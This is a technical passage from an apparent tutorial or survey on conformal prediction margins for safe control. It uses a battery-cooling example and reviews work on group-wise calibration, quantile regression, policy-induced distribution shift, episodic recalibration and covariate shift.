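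The reason is that if pack temperature, load and weather vary continuously, the calibration set will almost certainly not contain any one exact combination of them. Suppose a second world differs only in a tiny neighbourhood of one such state, where the pack always reaches 200 °C. If the neighbourhood is small enough, both worlds will nearly always produce the same calibration data, so the method will give the same bound in both. The bound must allow for 200 °C at least 90% of the time in the second world, so it must also do so in the first.

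The theorem assumes that the calibration set is finite, that the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution, and that each individual state has zero probability. If x takes only a few values, such as three pump settings, the engineer can calibrate for each one. If the error distribution changes smoothly with x, a method can approach the right coverage at each state as the data grow. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a battery pack because of its physics, but less reasonable for a robot whose wheel may roll from asphalt onto ice.

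Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A constant margin can achieve this if the engineer calibrates it at miscoverage αδ instead of α. As with the solvable missions, dividing by the group's share gives a failure rate of at most αδ/δ = α within the group. For the climbs, αδ is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, which requires at least 124 scores and gives a margin of 4.8 °C. The controller would plan to 40.2 °C on every drive, even though 44 °C would be enough in 92% of intervals.

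Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method does better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size. Better results are possible if the engineer names the groups in advance and keeps them simple relative to the amount of data. The groups may overlap, as hot days and steep climbs do. Their method computes a slightly corrected quantile for each group that is common enough, then uses the largest of these quantiles among the groups that contain the new state.

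### Learning the quantile directly

A network can learn the 90th percentile of the temperature directly, without first learning an average and an error estimate. Quantile regression trains it with a lopsided penalty. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each degree the output u(x) is too low and 0.1 for each degree it is too high. The average penalty is smallest when y exceeds u(x) 10% of the time, because raising u(x) slightly would then reduce the average penalty by 0.9 × 10% per degree and increase it by 0.1 × 90% per degree, which are equal.

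On its own, a learned percentile is not guaranteed to be accurate. In experiments by Romano and colleagues, neural networks trained to give 90% intervals covered 88.5% of new cases on average. They also cite quantile networks whose intervals were meant to cover 95% of cases but covered far fewer than 50% under some training settings.

Conformalized quantile regression corrects the learned percentile. For a ceiling, the score is y − u(x), and the controller imposes

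u(x) + q ≤ 45.

If the network is too cautious, q is negative, so the margin shrinks and the controller can use some of the space that the excess caution had ruled out. When there are limits on both sides, the network also learns a lower percentile l(x). The score is then max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)), and the interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q.

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 benchmark datasets, including medical spending, bike rentals and Facebook comments, with 20 random splits of each. The target coverage was 90%, and the three conformal methods below all came within 0.1 percentage points of it on average. Interval lengths are given as multiples of the average size of the quantity predicted.

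| Method, using neural networks | Average interval length |
|---|---|
| Constant margin | 2.16 |
| Normalised score | 1.81 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 |

A reduction of about a third is substantial, but none of these data came from a controller. An average over all cases can also hide what happens in the states where a constraint binds. Guaranteeing each end of the interval separately raised its length from 1.40 to 1.58. A temperature ceiling needs only the upper end, so the engineer can allocate all of α to it.

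The correction q is still one number for all states. If the network learns that the 90th percentile lies 0.9 °C above ŷ in ordinary driving and 4.8 °C above it on climbs, q is about zero and both groups get 90% coverage. If the training data contained few climbs and the network learns 0.9 °C everywhere, q is about 0.08 °C and the margin fails on every climb, as the constant margin did.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use this method in MPC with a control barrier function h. They predict how much slack the barrier condition will have after the next step, and the controller must keep the lower end of the calibrated interval at or above zero. The controller also updates the quantile during operation. In simulation, a point-sized robot and a quadrotor had to get past a circular obstacle under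 three kinds of random disturbance. Zhou and colleagues set α = 0.05 and ran each combination 100 times.

With no margin, the point robot never finished safely, and the quadrotor finished safely in 40% to 45% of runs. Two conformal controllers, one using an ordinary absolute-error score and one using quantile regression, were safe in every run. The quantile controller passed closer to the obstacle. Over 100 runs, the point robot's smallest gap to an obstacle of radius 1 was 0.003 to 0.006 with the quantile controller, depending on the disturbance, and 0.013 to 0.016 with the absolute-error controller.

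The disturbances had the same distribution in every state, so this was an easy test for state-dependent margins. Their effect on h still varied, because h uses squared distance and the same push changes it more when the robot is far from the obstacle. Errors were therefore smallest near the obstacle, where the constraint binds. The battery is the opposite case, with the largest errors where the constraint binds. These simulations are evidence that quantile regression can remove unnecessary caution, but not that it can find the dangerous states.

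### A separate margin for each group

If the engineer knows which states are hard, the most direct remedy is to calibrate them separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. The engineer applies the usual quantile rule to each group's n_g scores alone, with rank ⌈(n_g + 1)(1−α)⌉, as in the repair for solvable missions. Coverage is then at least 1 − α within each group. For the battery, the margins are 0.9 °C in ordinary driving and 4.8 °C on climbs, so the controller plans to a limit of 44.1 °C most of the time and cools hard only for climbs.

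The main drawback of calibrating each group separately is that it needs more data, because the minimum number of scores now applies to each group. If 8% of intervals are climbs, collecting the nine climb scores needed for α = 0.1 takes about 113 intervals, and collecting the 99 needed for α = 0.01 takes about 1,240. Splitting outside temperature, slope and battery age into three classes each would make 27 groups, some of them rare. Coverage is still an average within each group, so it may be lower for the steepest climbs than for other climbs.

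The engineer must also define the groups using information available to the controller before it acts. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) does this for robots that push against objects. A robot's motion is much harder to predict in some contact situations than in others, so the method assigns groups based on the robot's predicted next contacts, current state and action.

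*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) defines the groups by how close a robot is to the boundary of its safe set. Each group has its own miscoverage level and quantile, because a small perception error near the boundary can cause a violation, while a larger one in the interior usually does no harm. This concentrates protection near the boundary, which a constant margin can't do. The controller selects the group from the estimated state, so the engineer should sort the calibration data by estimated state too. Otherwise, a bad estimate could put the robot in the wrong group when it needs the larger margin.

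### Bounds that follow the state through a run

Groups can also support a guarantee for a whole run. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) do this in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* for machines that estimate their state with a neural network. They divide the state space into M regions. For each calibration run and each region, the score is the largest perception error while the machine is in that region, and the region's bound η_i is the quantile of those scores at miscoverage α/M. By the union bound,

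P(the error at every step k is at most η(x_k)) ≥ 1 − α,

where η(x) is the bound for the region that contains x. With seven regions and α = 0.05, each region needs at least 139 runs that pass through it.

Rather than tightening a controller's constraint, Waite and colleagues keep the controller fixed and compute a reachable set for each time step, which contains every state the machine could be in if its errors stay within the bounds. Smaller sets make it easier to prove that the machine stays safe. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, with large errors in some parts of the track and small ones in others. With seven regions, the widest reachable set measured 0.115, about half the 0.225 they obtained with the time-weighted margins of Cleaveland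 and colleagues, but the computation took about five times as long.

The placement of the regions mattered a great deal. Waite and colleagues chose the boundaries by automated search on separate runs. When they instead cut the track into five equal parts, the widest set measured 0.520, which was worse than with four equal parts and much worse than with time-weighted margins.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) allowed the regions unequal shares of α and gave the time-weighted method more data to fit its weights. The time-weighted method's widest set then shrank to 0.177, so the original comparison had somewhat overstated the advantage of the regional bounds. The regional bounds were still tighter on Mountain Car, with a total width of 4.36 over all steps against 5.51 for the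 time-weighted method, and 95.2% of test runs stayed within them.

The advantage almost disappeared for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. The reachable sets covered 2.456 m² with regional bounds and 2.469 m² with time-weighted ones, and the car's verified distance from the walls was about 21 cm instead of 20 cm. The regional bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, and Geng and colleagues attribute the excess over the 95% target to the union bound.

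A controller that used such bounds as margins would have only an estimate of its true state. To be safe, it would have to use the largest bound among all the regions that state might be in.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) starts from a learned covariance, as *Pixels to Proofs* does, but gives more weight to calibration cases close to the planned state and action instead of using fixed regions. The new case has weight 1, and each calibration case has a weight between 0 and 1. The bound is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least (1−α)/α, or 9 for α = 0.1. This is the minimum-sample formula with the sum of the weights in place of the number of cases. Where calibration data are sparse, the margin therefore becomes infinite instead of misleadingly small. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the method assumes that nearby states have similar errors.

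### Errors that never enter the scores

All these remedies change how the engineer scores and sorts the calibration errors. They can't help if the recorded errors are inaccurate or measure the wrong thing.

**The sensor is biased.** Suppose the pack's thermometer reads 2 °C low, and the engineer used it to collect both the training and calibration data. The network learns to predict the low readings and its errors look normal, so the margin is still 1.8 °C. The controller keeps the reading below 45 °C with 90% probability, but the pack itself may reach 47 °C. More test data from the same thermometer would confirm the 90% figure. Random sensor noise is usually less dangerous, since it tends to spread the scores out and enlarge the margin.

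Hsu and Tsukamoto, whose margin covers errors in the learned dynamics, note that noisy measurements require a separate conformal bound on the error in the estimated state. To calculate that bound, the engineer needs a more accurate reference instrument for at least some runs. If the engineer knows only that the thermometer's bias is at most b degrees, they can subtract b as well as q from the planned limit.

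If the network was trained on the calibration data, the margin comes from training errors and is too small. The margin can also be too small if an engineer trains several networks, computes a margin for each on the same calibration set, and keeps the network with the smallest. Suppose 20 networks are equally accurate and make independent errors. With 99 calibration intervals and α = 0.1, the smallest of the 20 margins would cover only about 84% of new errors on average. Real networks make similar mistakes, so the loss of coverage would probably be smaller. The engineer can avoid it by choosing the network on one set of data and computing the margin on another.

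**An important variable is missing.** Suppose 8% of the cars in a fleet have a partly blocked coolant line that no sensor detects, and the prediction errors for those cars are always between 3 and 5 °C. The arithmetic is the same as for the climbs, so a margin of just under 1 °C covers 90% of intervals across the fleet but none in the affected cars. This time the engineer can't put those cars in a separate group, and σ̂ can't reflect the blockage because it isn't among the model's inputs.

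Adding a sensor would solve the problem. Without one, the engineer can treat each car as one record, as with whole drives, and score it by its largest error over, say, a month. At α = 0.1, the resulting margin covers every error in a month for at least 90% of cars. The margin would be large, and the 8% of cars with blocked lines could still all be among the cars it fails to cover, so the engineer would need a smaller α to protect them.

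**The limit itself can be wrong.** The margin accounts for the difference between y and ŷ, but not for an error in the 45 °C limit. If an ageing cell is already at risk at 43 °C, a controller that keeps it below 45 °C with 90% probability can meet its specification and still damage the cell.

When nobody can write the limit down, it may be possible to learn it from examples. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from states in which a robot following a given policy went wrong. Every state within a distance r of one of these belongs to a suspect region. The method sets r from the distances between the recorded states and their nearest neighbours, using full conformal prediction, which holds no data back and so suits rare failures. On average, the region contains at least a chosen fraction of the error states that the policy would reach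 in future. The guarantee does not limit how many safe states the region wrongly includes, and it depends on people recognising the failures.

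## Why can using the margin invalidate it?

Calibration scores, even accurate ones, come from actions the controller chose before it had the margin. Once it uses the margin, it chooses different actions, which may have larger prediction errors. One reason is selection, in which a controller searching for an action that looks safe tends to find one whose danger the network has underestimated. The other is policy-induced shift, in which the controller's new behaviour leads to states or inputs that the model predicts less well.

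### Choosing the action that looks safest

Suppose the battery controller can choose among ten combinations of pump speed and chiller power, all of which would bring the pack to the same peak temperature. Suppose also that the network's errors y − ŷ for these combinations are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A margin of 1.28 °C then covers the error for any one combination with probability 90%.

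The controller picks the combination with the lowest predicted temperature. Because the true temperatures are equal, this is always the one the network underestimated most. The margin covers that error only if it covers the errors of all ten combinations, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chosen combination runs 1.54 °C hotter than predicted on average, which is more than the margin.

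The largest of ten errors is not exchangeable with the error of a combination picked at random, even though the network and the weather have not changed and each of the ten errors still has its old distribution. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

It can lead directly to overheating. If all ten combinations would take the pack just above 45 °C, each has a 10% chance of a prediction low enough to satisfy the tightened constraint. At least one unsafe combination looks acceptable in about 65% of such intervals. A controller that minimises energy has the same problem, because a low-energy but risky action satisfies the constraint only when the network underestimates its temperature.

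The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If all ten errors were identical, coverage would stay at 90%. If exactly one of the ten exceeded the margin every time, coverage would be zero. Neighbouring coolant settings probably have similar errors, which limits the loss of coverage. Real differences between the actions limit it too. If the true temperatures also followed a normal distribution across combinations, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the choice would depend mostly on those differences and coverage would be about 79%. But with 100 equally good actions and independent errors, coverage falls to 0.003%, and a planner may compare thousands of action sequences.

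An engineer can fix this by applying the selection rule during calibration and scoring only the action it picks. In the example, this raises the margin from 1.28 °C to 2.31 °C. Scoring the worst case over all available actions, as Natraj and colleagues do for plans, gives the same margin here and also holds for any other selection rule.

The first repair works because the rule "pick the lowest prediction" doesn't use the margin q. A controller that picks the lowest-cost action with ŷ + q ≤ 45 does use it, so the engineer would already need q to collect the calibration data from which q is computed.

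### A margin that drives the machine out of its safe set

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this circularity in which correct calibration on safe runs produces a margin that makes every later run unsafe. (A CBF is a control barrier function, and a CLF, or control Lyapunov function, is its counterpart for stability.)

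The state is a single number x, and the machine is safe while x ≥ 0, so the barrier function is h(x) = x. Each run lasts T = 2 time units and starts at a random x₀ between 0 and 1. The controller sets an input u. The learned model and the true system are

model: dx/dt = u

truth: dx/dt = −(1 + x)u.

The model predicts that a positive input raises x, but such an input actually lowers x. The model error is the difference between the actual and predicted rates of change of x, −(2 + x)u, so it grows in proportion to the input.

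1. **Calibration runs.** The engineer applies a constant input of u = −0.3. The true rate is then 0.3(1 + x), which gives x(t) = (1 + x₀)e^(0.3t) − 1. This only rises from its starting value, so every calibration run is safe.
2. **Scores.** The score is the largest error during the run. Its size at any moment is 0.3(2 + x), which peaks at the end, when x is largest. Since e^0.6 is about 1.822, the score is 0.3 × (1 + 1.822(1 + x₀)). It ranges from 0.85 for x₀ = 0 to 1.39 for x₀ = 1.
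3. **Margin.** For α = 0.1 and plenty of data, the quantile is the score of a run that starts at 0.9. That is 0.3 × (1 + 1.822 × 1.9), or about 1.34.
4. **Controller.** With γ = 0.5, the tightened barrier condition is u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The controller would prefer to keep u = −0.3 and deviates no further than the condition requires, so it sets u = 1.34 − 0.5x. Between x = 0 and x = 1, this input lies between 0.84 and 1.34.
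5. **Outcome.** The true rate is now −(1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x), which is −1.34 or lower everywhere between 0 and 1. A run that starts at 1 or below therefore reaches zero by time 0.75 at the latest. The rate there is still −1.34, so x continues below zero.

Every run leaves the safe set. The error also exceeds the margin in every run, so coverage is 0% instead of 90%. This happens because the error is at least 2.5 at the start of each run, while the largest possible calibration score was 1.39.

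The margin causes the failure. Without it, the condition would be u ≥ −0.5x, and the controller would use the larger of −0.3 and −0.5x. That input is never positive, so x would never fall and every run would be safe. Recalibrating on the new runs makes the errors larger, because the scores from those runs are about 2.7, and a controller with a margin that size uses inputs so large that its errors start at about 5.5.

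An engineer would probably notice this mistake. During calibration the model predicted a rate of −0.3, while the actual rate was always at least +0.3, and any plot of predictions against measurements would reveal the difference. So the example proves that the guarantee can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often controllers fail this way. As in ordinary machines, the model error grows with the input, and the margin requires larger inputs than the calibration runs used.

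### The assumption that fails

The algebra in step 4 is the tightened barrier condition of Hsu and Tsukamoto, who prove that a controller satisfying it keeps the machine safe for a whole run with probability at least 1 − α. The counterexample doesn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem assumes that the new run's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, and in the counterexample the new run's score always ranks last.

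The assumption holds if the engineer fixes the policy in advance and uses it for both calibration and deployment. But that policy must also satisfy the barrier condition with a margin that comes from its own calibration runs, and meeting both requirements is difficult. Fixing the policy beforehand also prevents the engineer from using the margin to design the controller, which was the reason for computing it.

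Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest relaxing the exchangeability assumption by weighting the calibration scores and accepting some loss of coverage. This can't help in the counterexample, where the old and new scores don't overlap at all, so the guaranteed coverage would fall to essentially zero.

In practice the shift is sometimes harmless. In one of Hsu and Tsukamoto's four simulated tests, a car had to stay at least one second behind a slower car for five seconds. From 30 starting states, the controller with the conformal margin kept this gap, and one without a margin did not. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repeated another of the four tests, an inverted pendulum, with a cruder learned model. A margin calibrated once still covered the error in 98% of runs, and all runs met the stability requirement, compared with 36% without a margin.

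### Allowing for the next change of policy

To restore the guarantee, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues work in episodes. In episode j, the controller uses margin r(j) in a fresh set of runs, and the engineer computes the conformal quantile q(j) of their scores. That quantile is valid for the controller that produced the runs. The next controller will have a different margin and will therefore behave differently, so the new margin must satisfy

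r(j+1) ≥ q(j) + M,

where M is a bound on how much the change of policy can raise the score.

This works because, from the same starting state, the new controller's score is at most q(j) + M whenever the old controller's is at most q(j). The old controller's bound holds with probability at least 1 − α, so the new one's does too. The new bound also holds in the next episode because the starting states come from the same distribution and are the only source of randomness in this setting. Gendler and colleagues introduced this technique, called adversarially robust conformal prediction, in 2022 for worst-case perturbations of data. Here the change of policy takes the place of the perturbation.

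The guarantee is calibration-conditional and applies to each episode separately, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data. With δ = 0.05 and 20 episodes, the union bound on the probability that at least one margin is invalid is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so it can't guarantee that all 20 margins are valid.

### How large the allowance has to be

The bound M has to cover two effects of a new policy. It chooses different inputs in the same state, and over time it also brings the machine to different states. Let D be the largest difference between the inputs that the two controllers choose in any one state. The derivation assumes that the dynamics, the model and the controller are all Lipschitz continuous:

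- L_x and L_u limit how strongly the true rate of change depends on the state and the input.
- E_x and E_u do the same for the model error.
- L_π limits how strongly the controller's input depends on the state.

Two runs from the same start drift apart because their inputs differ by up to D. Any existing gap can then widen further, because the system and the controller both respond to the state. If Δ is the gap between the runs, then

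dΔ/dt ≤ ΛΔ + L_u D, with Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

Since Δ starts at zero, it is at most (L_u/Λ)(e^(Λt) − 1)D at time t. The score can then change by at most M = β_T D, where

β_T = E_u + (E_x + E_u L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1).

This bound grows exponentially with T, so it is useless for long runs. If all five constants equal 1, β_T = e^(2T), which is about 7 for T = 1, 55 for T = 2 and 22,000 for T = 5. The bound assumes that every gap widens as fast as possible, even when feedback pulls the runs back together. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore allow the engineer to estimate β_T from data, which adds the estimate's probability of error to δ.

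There is one more circularity to resolve. M depends on the new controller, which depends on the new margin. The engineer can search numerically for the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality. Alternatively, suppose that changing the margin by one unit changes the controller's input by at most L_U. Then M is at most κ|r(j+1) − r(j)|, with κ = β_T L_U, and for κ < 1 the smallest valid margin has a closed form:

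r(j+1) = (q(j) + κr(j)) / (1 + κ) if q(j) is below r(j),

r(j+1) = (q(j) − κr(j)) / (1 − κ) otherwise.

For example, suppose a battery controller has a margin of 0.30 °C per minute on the warming rate, and κ = 0.3. If new runs give a quantile of 0.20, the margin can fall only to 0.223, because lowering it changes the controller's behaviour. Raising it also changes the behaviour, so if the new runs give a quantile of 0.40, the margin must rise to 0.443.

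Ideally the margin settles at a value r* that equals the quantile of the errors it produces. For κ < 1 there can be at most one such value. Convergence to it is guaranteed only for κ < 1/3, because the update can be off in two ways. If the current margin is a distance e from r*, the true quantile can be off by κe, and the term κr(j) in the formula by another κe. Dividing by 1 − κ in the worse case gives

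new distance ≤ 2κe/(1 − κ) + (error in estimating the quantile)/(1 − κ).

The factor 2κ/(1 − κ) is below 1 exactly when κ < 1/3. At κ = 0.3 it is 6/7, so the margin's distance from r* shrinks by at least a seventh per episode, apart from estimation error. If that error never exceeds C, the margin eventually stays within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*, or 10C for κ = 0.3. For κ between 1/3 and 1, each new margin is still valid, but the sequence may not settle.

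The repair can't produce a margin for the counterexample, and returning none is the right result. Near a margin of 1.34, raising the margin by 1 raises the errors by about 2, so κ is at least 2 and raising the margin never makes it large enough to cover the errors it causes.

### A test in a maze

In the main safety test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a robot that had to pass 17 round obstacles on its way to a goal. Near the obstacles, a disturbance that the model ignores turned the robot's commanded velocity by up to 32°. The test ran for 20 episodes, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs of 12 seconds. The target was 90% coverage with δ = 0.05. These are the results of the last episode:

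| Method | Margin | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 0.668 | 100% |
| Recalibrated without M | 2.336 | 0.872 | 100% |
| Recalibrated with M | 2.380 | 0.998 | 100% |

Only the repaired method met the coverage target. The other two missed by more than the table suggests, because all three methods used a stricter quantile level to satisfy δ. With 200 runs and the Hoeffding correction, q is the 198th smallest score, which should cover almost 99% of runs from the same controller. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop to 87.2%, so the controller's behaviour was presumably still changing from one episode to the next.

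However, the two invalid margins were just as safe as the valid one. The scores were so close together that a margin 2% smaller lost an eighth of the coverage. The condition already allows for an error in the worst direction, so an error slightly above the margin rarely matters. The test therefore shows that the guarantee failed, but not that repairing it prevented an accident.

The experiment also doesn't test the full theory, because the paper sets κ = 0.3 without deriving it. The analytic formula would give a much larger value. The robot steers toward the goal with a gain of 0.6 per second, so over 12 seconds the exponential alone is at least e^7.2, or about 1,300, and κ would be in the hundreds. The true sensitivity may well be close to 0.3, since that steering draws neighbouring runs together. But without a derivation of κ or an estimate from data, the theorem doesn't guarantee the high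 coverage seen in the experiment.

A simulation of quadcopters flying between columns gave a more realistic version of the counterexample. Larger margins made the quadcopters stop abruptly when the way ahead was blocked. Their model ignored damping and was less accurate during sharp changes of speed, so larger margins increased the model error. With the margin calibrated once, the quadcopters tried to fly through and got stuck. Iterating shrank the margin enough for them to pass consistently while keeping the required distance. The margin settled in both the quadcopter test (κ = 0.6) and the pendulum test (κ = 0.8). Neither value satisfies the sufficient condition κ < 1/3, so that condition is not necessary.

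### Pedestrians who react to the car

Other people's reactions can also invalidate the margin, even if the car's own dynamics are known exactly. Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee for planning among pedestrians assumes that the car doesn't influence them. But a pedestrian may cross in front of a slow car and wait for a fast one. If a smaller margin lets the car drive faster or closer, the recorded paths no longer represent what pedestrians will do.

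Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) originally designed the episodic method for this problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The planner fixes the car's inputs for a whole run, and M bounds how far a change in those inputs can move the pedestrian. The derivation first bounds how much the new inputs change the car's path, and then how much the new path and inputs change the pedestrian's path. The method also needs an initial margin that is already safe, such as a 2 m radius around the predicted path. The episodes can then reduce this margin.

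In a simulation, a pedestrian walked at a constant speed but moved away from the car when it came close. The predictor was designed to ignore this reaction. Each episode had 1,000 runs, and the target coverage was 90%.

- With the repair, the margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above the target.
- With recalibration but no allowance M, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered once the margin stabilised.
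- With a margin of about 0.54 from runs in which the pedestrian didn't react, coverage collapsed to nearly zero and did not recover.

These figures measure coverage of the pedestrian's path, not collisions. Many of the errors were probably harmless because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The main benefit of the repair was a smaller margin, which fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one episode and to 1.02 m after five, and the quadcopter made more progress toward its goal. No method caused a collision, even those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions, which meant that a change in one aircraft's policy hardly affected the rest.

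The Lipschitz assumption about people is the weak point for real traffic. It requires a small change in the car's motion to cause only a proportionally small change in the pedestrian's. But if the car slows by a fraction of a metre per second, a pedestrian may cross instead of waiting, which changes their position by several metres. No finite Lipschitz constant covers such a jump, and one large enough to approximate it would push κ far above 1. An estimate of the constant from recorded runs could easily miss the few cases where a small change in speed alters the pedestrian's decision.

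A simpler approach is to alternate between planning and recalibrating until neither the plan nor the margin changes. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, an earlier method for robots in crowds does this, but its guarantee applies only after convergence, which may never happen. Their method gives a guarantee for every episode, including those before convergence.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

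It is hard to bound how the world will respond to a new policy, but a controller can calculate exactly how its own choices would change. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a policy known to be safe and a more aggressive one trained for performance, and use the safe policy's data to determine how far the new policy may depart from it.

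Both policies must choose actions at random with known probabilities. Suppose the battery's old policy and its proposed replacement behave as follows:

| Coolant flow | Overheats | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% of the time | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| High | never | 60% | 10% |

The old policy overheats the pack in 3.5% of intervals. To predict the new policy's rate from the old records, the engineer weights each record by the ratio of the two probabilities. Records with low flow get a weight of 6, those with medium flow a weight of 1, and those with high flow a weight of 1/6. The weighted overheating rate is 13.5%, above a tolerance of 10%.

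The engineer can then cap the ratio. With a cap of 2, the controller draws an action from the new policy, but when it draws a low flow, it keeps it only a third of the time and otherwise draws again. It then chooses low, medium and high flow in about 33%, 50% and 17% of intervals, and the pack overheats in about 9%. A very small cap reproduces the old policy, and a very large cap reproduces the new one.

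Choosing the cap raises the selection problem again. If the engineer estimates the risk for many caps and picks the loosest that looks acceptable, they are more likely to pick one whose risk was underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues instead add a conservative amount to each estimate and choose a cap only if it and every safer cap still pass. They prove a bound on the expected loss that holds for finite data, even if the loss does not always fall as the cap tightens. The proof requires the calibration procedure to be stable, meaning that replacing one record changes the result only slightly.

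In the counterexample, this approach would have kept the machine safe. The calibration controller never used a positive input, so the ratio for every positive input is infinite and no finite cap permits one. The machine would have continued with its old policy. But the method also can't certify an action that the safe policy never takes. Standard MPC and barrier controllers choose a single action in each state, so an engineer would first have to add randomness to them.

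The method assumes that the environment responds to a given action in the same way under both policies. A pedestrian who reacts to the car's current speed can satisfy this assumption, but one who learns over several weeks that the cars have become more aggressive violates it. Long runs are also harder to handle, because earlier actions determine which states come later. An engineer could treat a whole run as one action, but the ratios from each step then multiply. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 20 steps gives 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so a few unusual runs could dominate the estimate.

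Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on medical question answering, on choosing which data to collect next, and on designing biological molecules. In the last task, a moderate risk limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made. None of the tests involved a physical controller, so we don't yet know how useful the methods are for robots or batteries.

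## What guarantee remains when deployment conditions differ from calibration?

Calibration data can become outdated even if the controller's policy stays the same, for example when winter comes, the coolant pump wears, or the car maker starts selling in a mountainous country. The new scores then come from a different distribution, and the rank argument no longer guarantees coverage of 1 − α. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues could bound the effect of a new policy because the engineer chooses the policy, but the engineer can't choose conditions such as the weather. How much of the guarantee remains depends on how far the distribution of scores has moved.

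### The basic loss of coverage

Let P be the distribution of the calibration scores and Q the distribution of the scores in deployment. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event A:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no values in common. Suppose the distance is ε. For any particular margin q, "the score is at most q" is an event, so its probability under Q is at most ε lower than under P. Averaging over the draw of the calibration set gives

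coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − ε,

as long as the new case is independent of the calibration set.

For example, suppose 5% of drives come from a condition that no calibration record contains, such as towing a caravan, and the other 95% are the same as before. The distance is then at most 0.05, and a 90% guarantee becomes 85%. (The exact worst case is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, when the margin fails on every drive with a caravan.)

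Most shifts reduce coverage by less than the bound allows. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and wear raises every error by 0.2 °C. The total variation distance between the old and new error distributions is then about 0.04. Under the bound, coverage could fall from 90% to 86%, or from 99% to 95%, but it actually falls to 88.1% and 98.7%.

A change in the inputs also does not reduce coverage if the scores keep their distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the distance between the score distributions is never larger than the distance between the full data distributions, and is often much smaller. For example, if a fleet starts driving more in the evening but the network predicts equally well at all hours, coverage stays the same.

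When one score covers a whole run, ε must measure the shift in the distribution of that score, which can be much larger than the shift at any single step. If the distribution at each of 20 independent steps shifts by 1%, the distribution of the run's score can shift by up to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

### Why strict targets tolerate almost no shift

The engineer compensates for a shift of ε by raising the quantile level from 1 − α to 1 − α + ε. The table shows this adjustment for the 99 battery intervals from earlier.

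| Target α | Shift ε | Quantile level | Minimum number of scores | Battery margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 9 | 1.8 °C |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 2.3 °C |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 99 | 4.1 °C |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 99 | 4.1 °C |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 199 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | no number is enough | infinite |

Allowing for 5% of drives to be unfamiliar widens the margin by half a degree at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.01 no finite margin can allow for even 1%. Barber and colleagues warn that an addition to the failure rate matters most when the target rate is very small. If 5% of drives are unfamiliar, a failure bound of 10% rises to 15%, but a bound of 1% rises to 6%.

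Having some calibration data from the new condition helps a great deal. Suppose a condition made up a fifth of the calibration distribution and then becomes the whole of deployment. The total variation distance between calibration and deployment could be as large as 0.8, which makes the total variation bound useless. But dividing α by the condition's share, as for the solvable missions, limits the new failure rate to α/0.2, or 5% for α = 0.01. An engineer who expects snow should therefore try to include some data from snow in the calibration set, even if the proportion is wrong.

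### Reweighting when only the inputs change

Sometimes the engineer knows how conditions have changed and can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the distribution of inputs x changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. In the mountainous country the car meets more steep climbs, but each climb is no harder to predict than a similar climb at home.

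The correction uses the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (density of x in deployment) / (density of x in calibration).

Each calibration score gets the weight w(xᵢ). The new case gets the weight w(x), placed at infinity because its score is unknown. Dividing by the total gives

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The margin is the smallest score q for which the scores up to q have a combined weight of at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal quantile.

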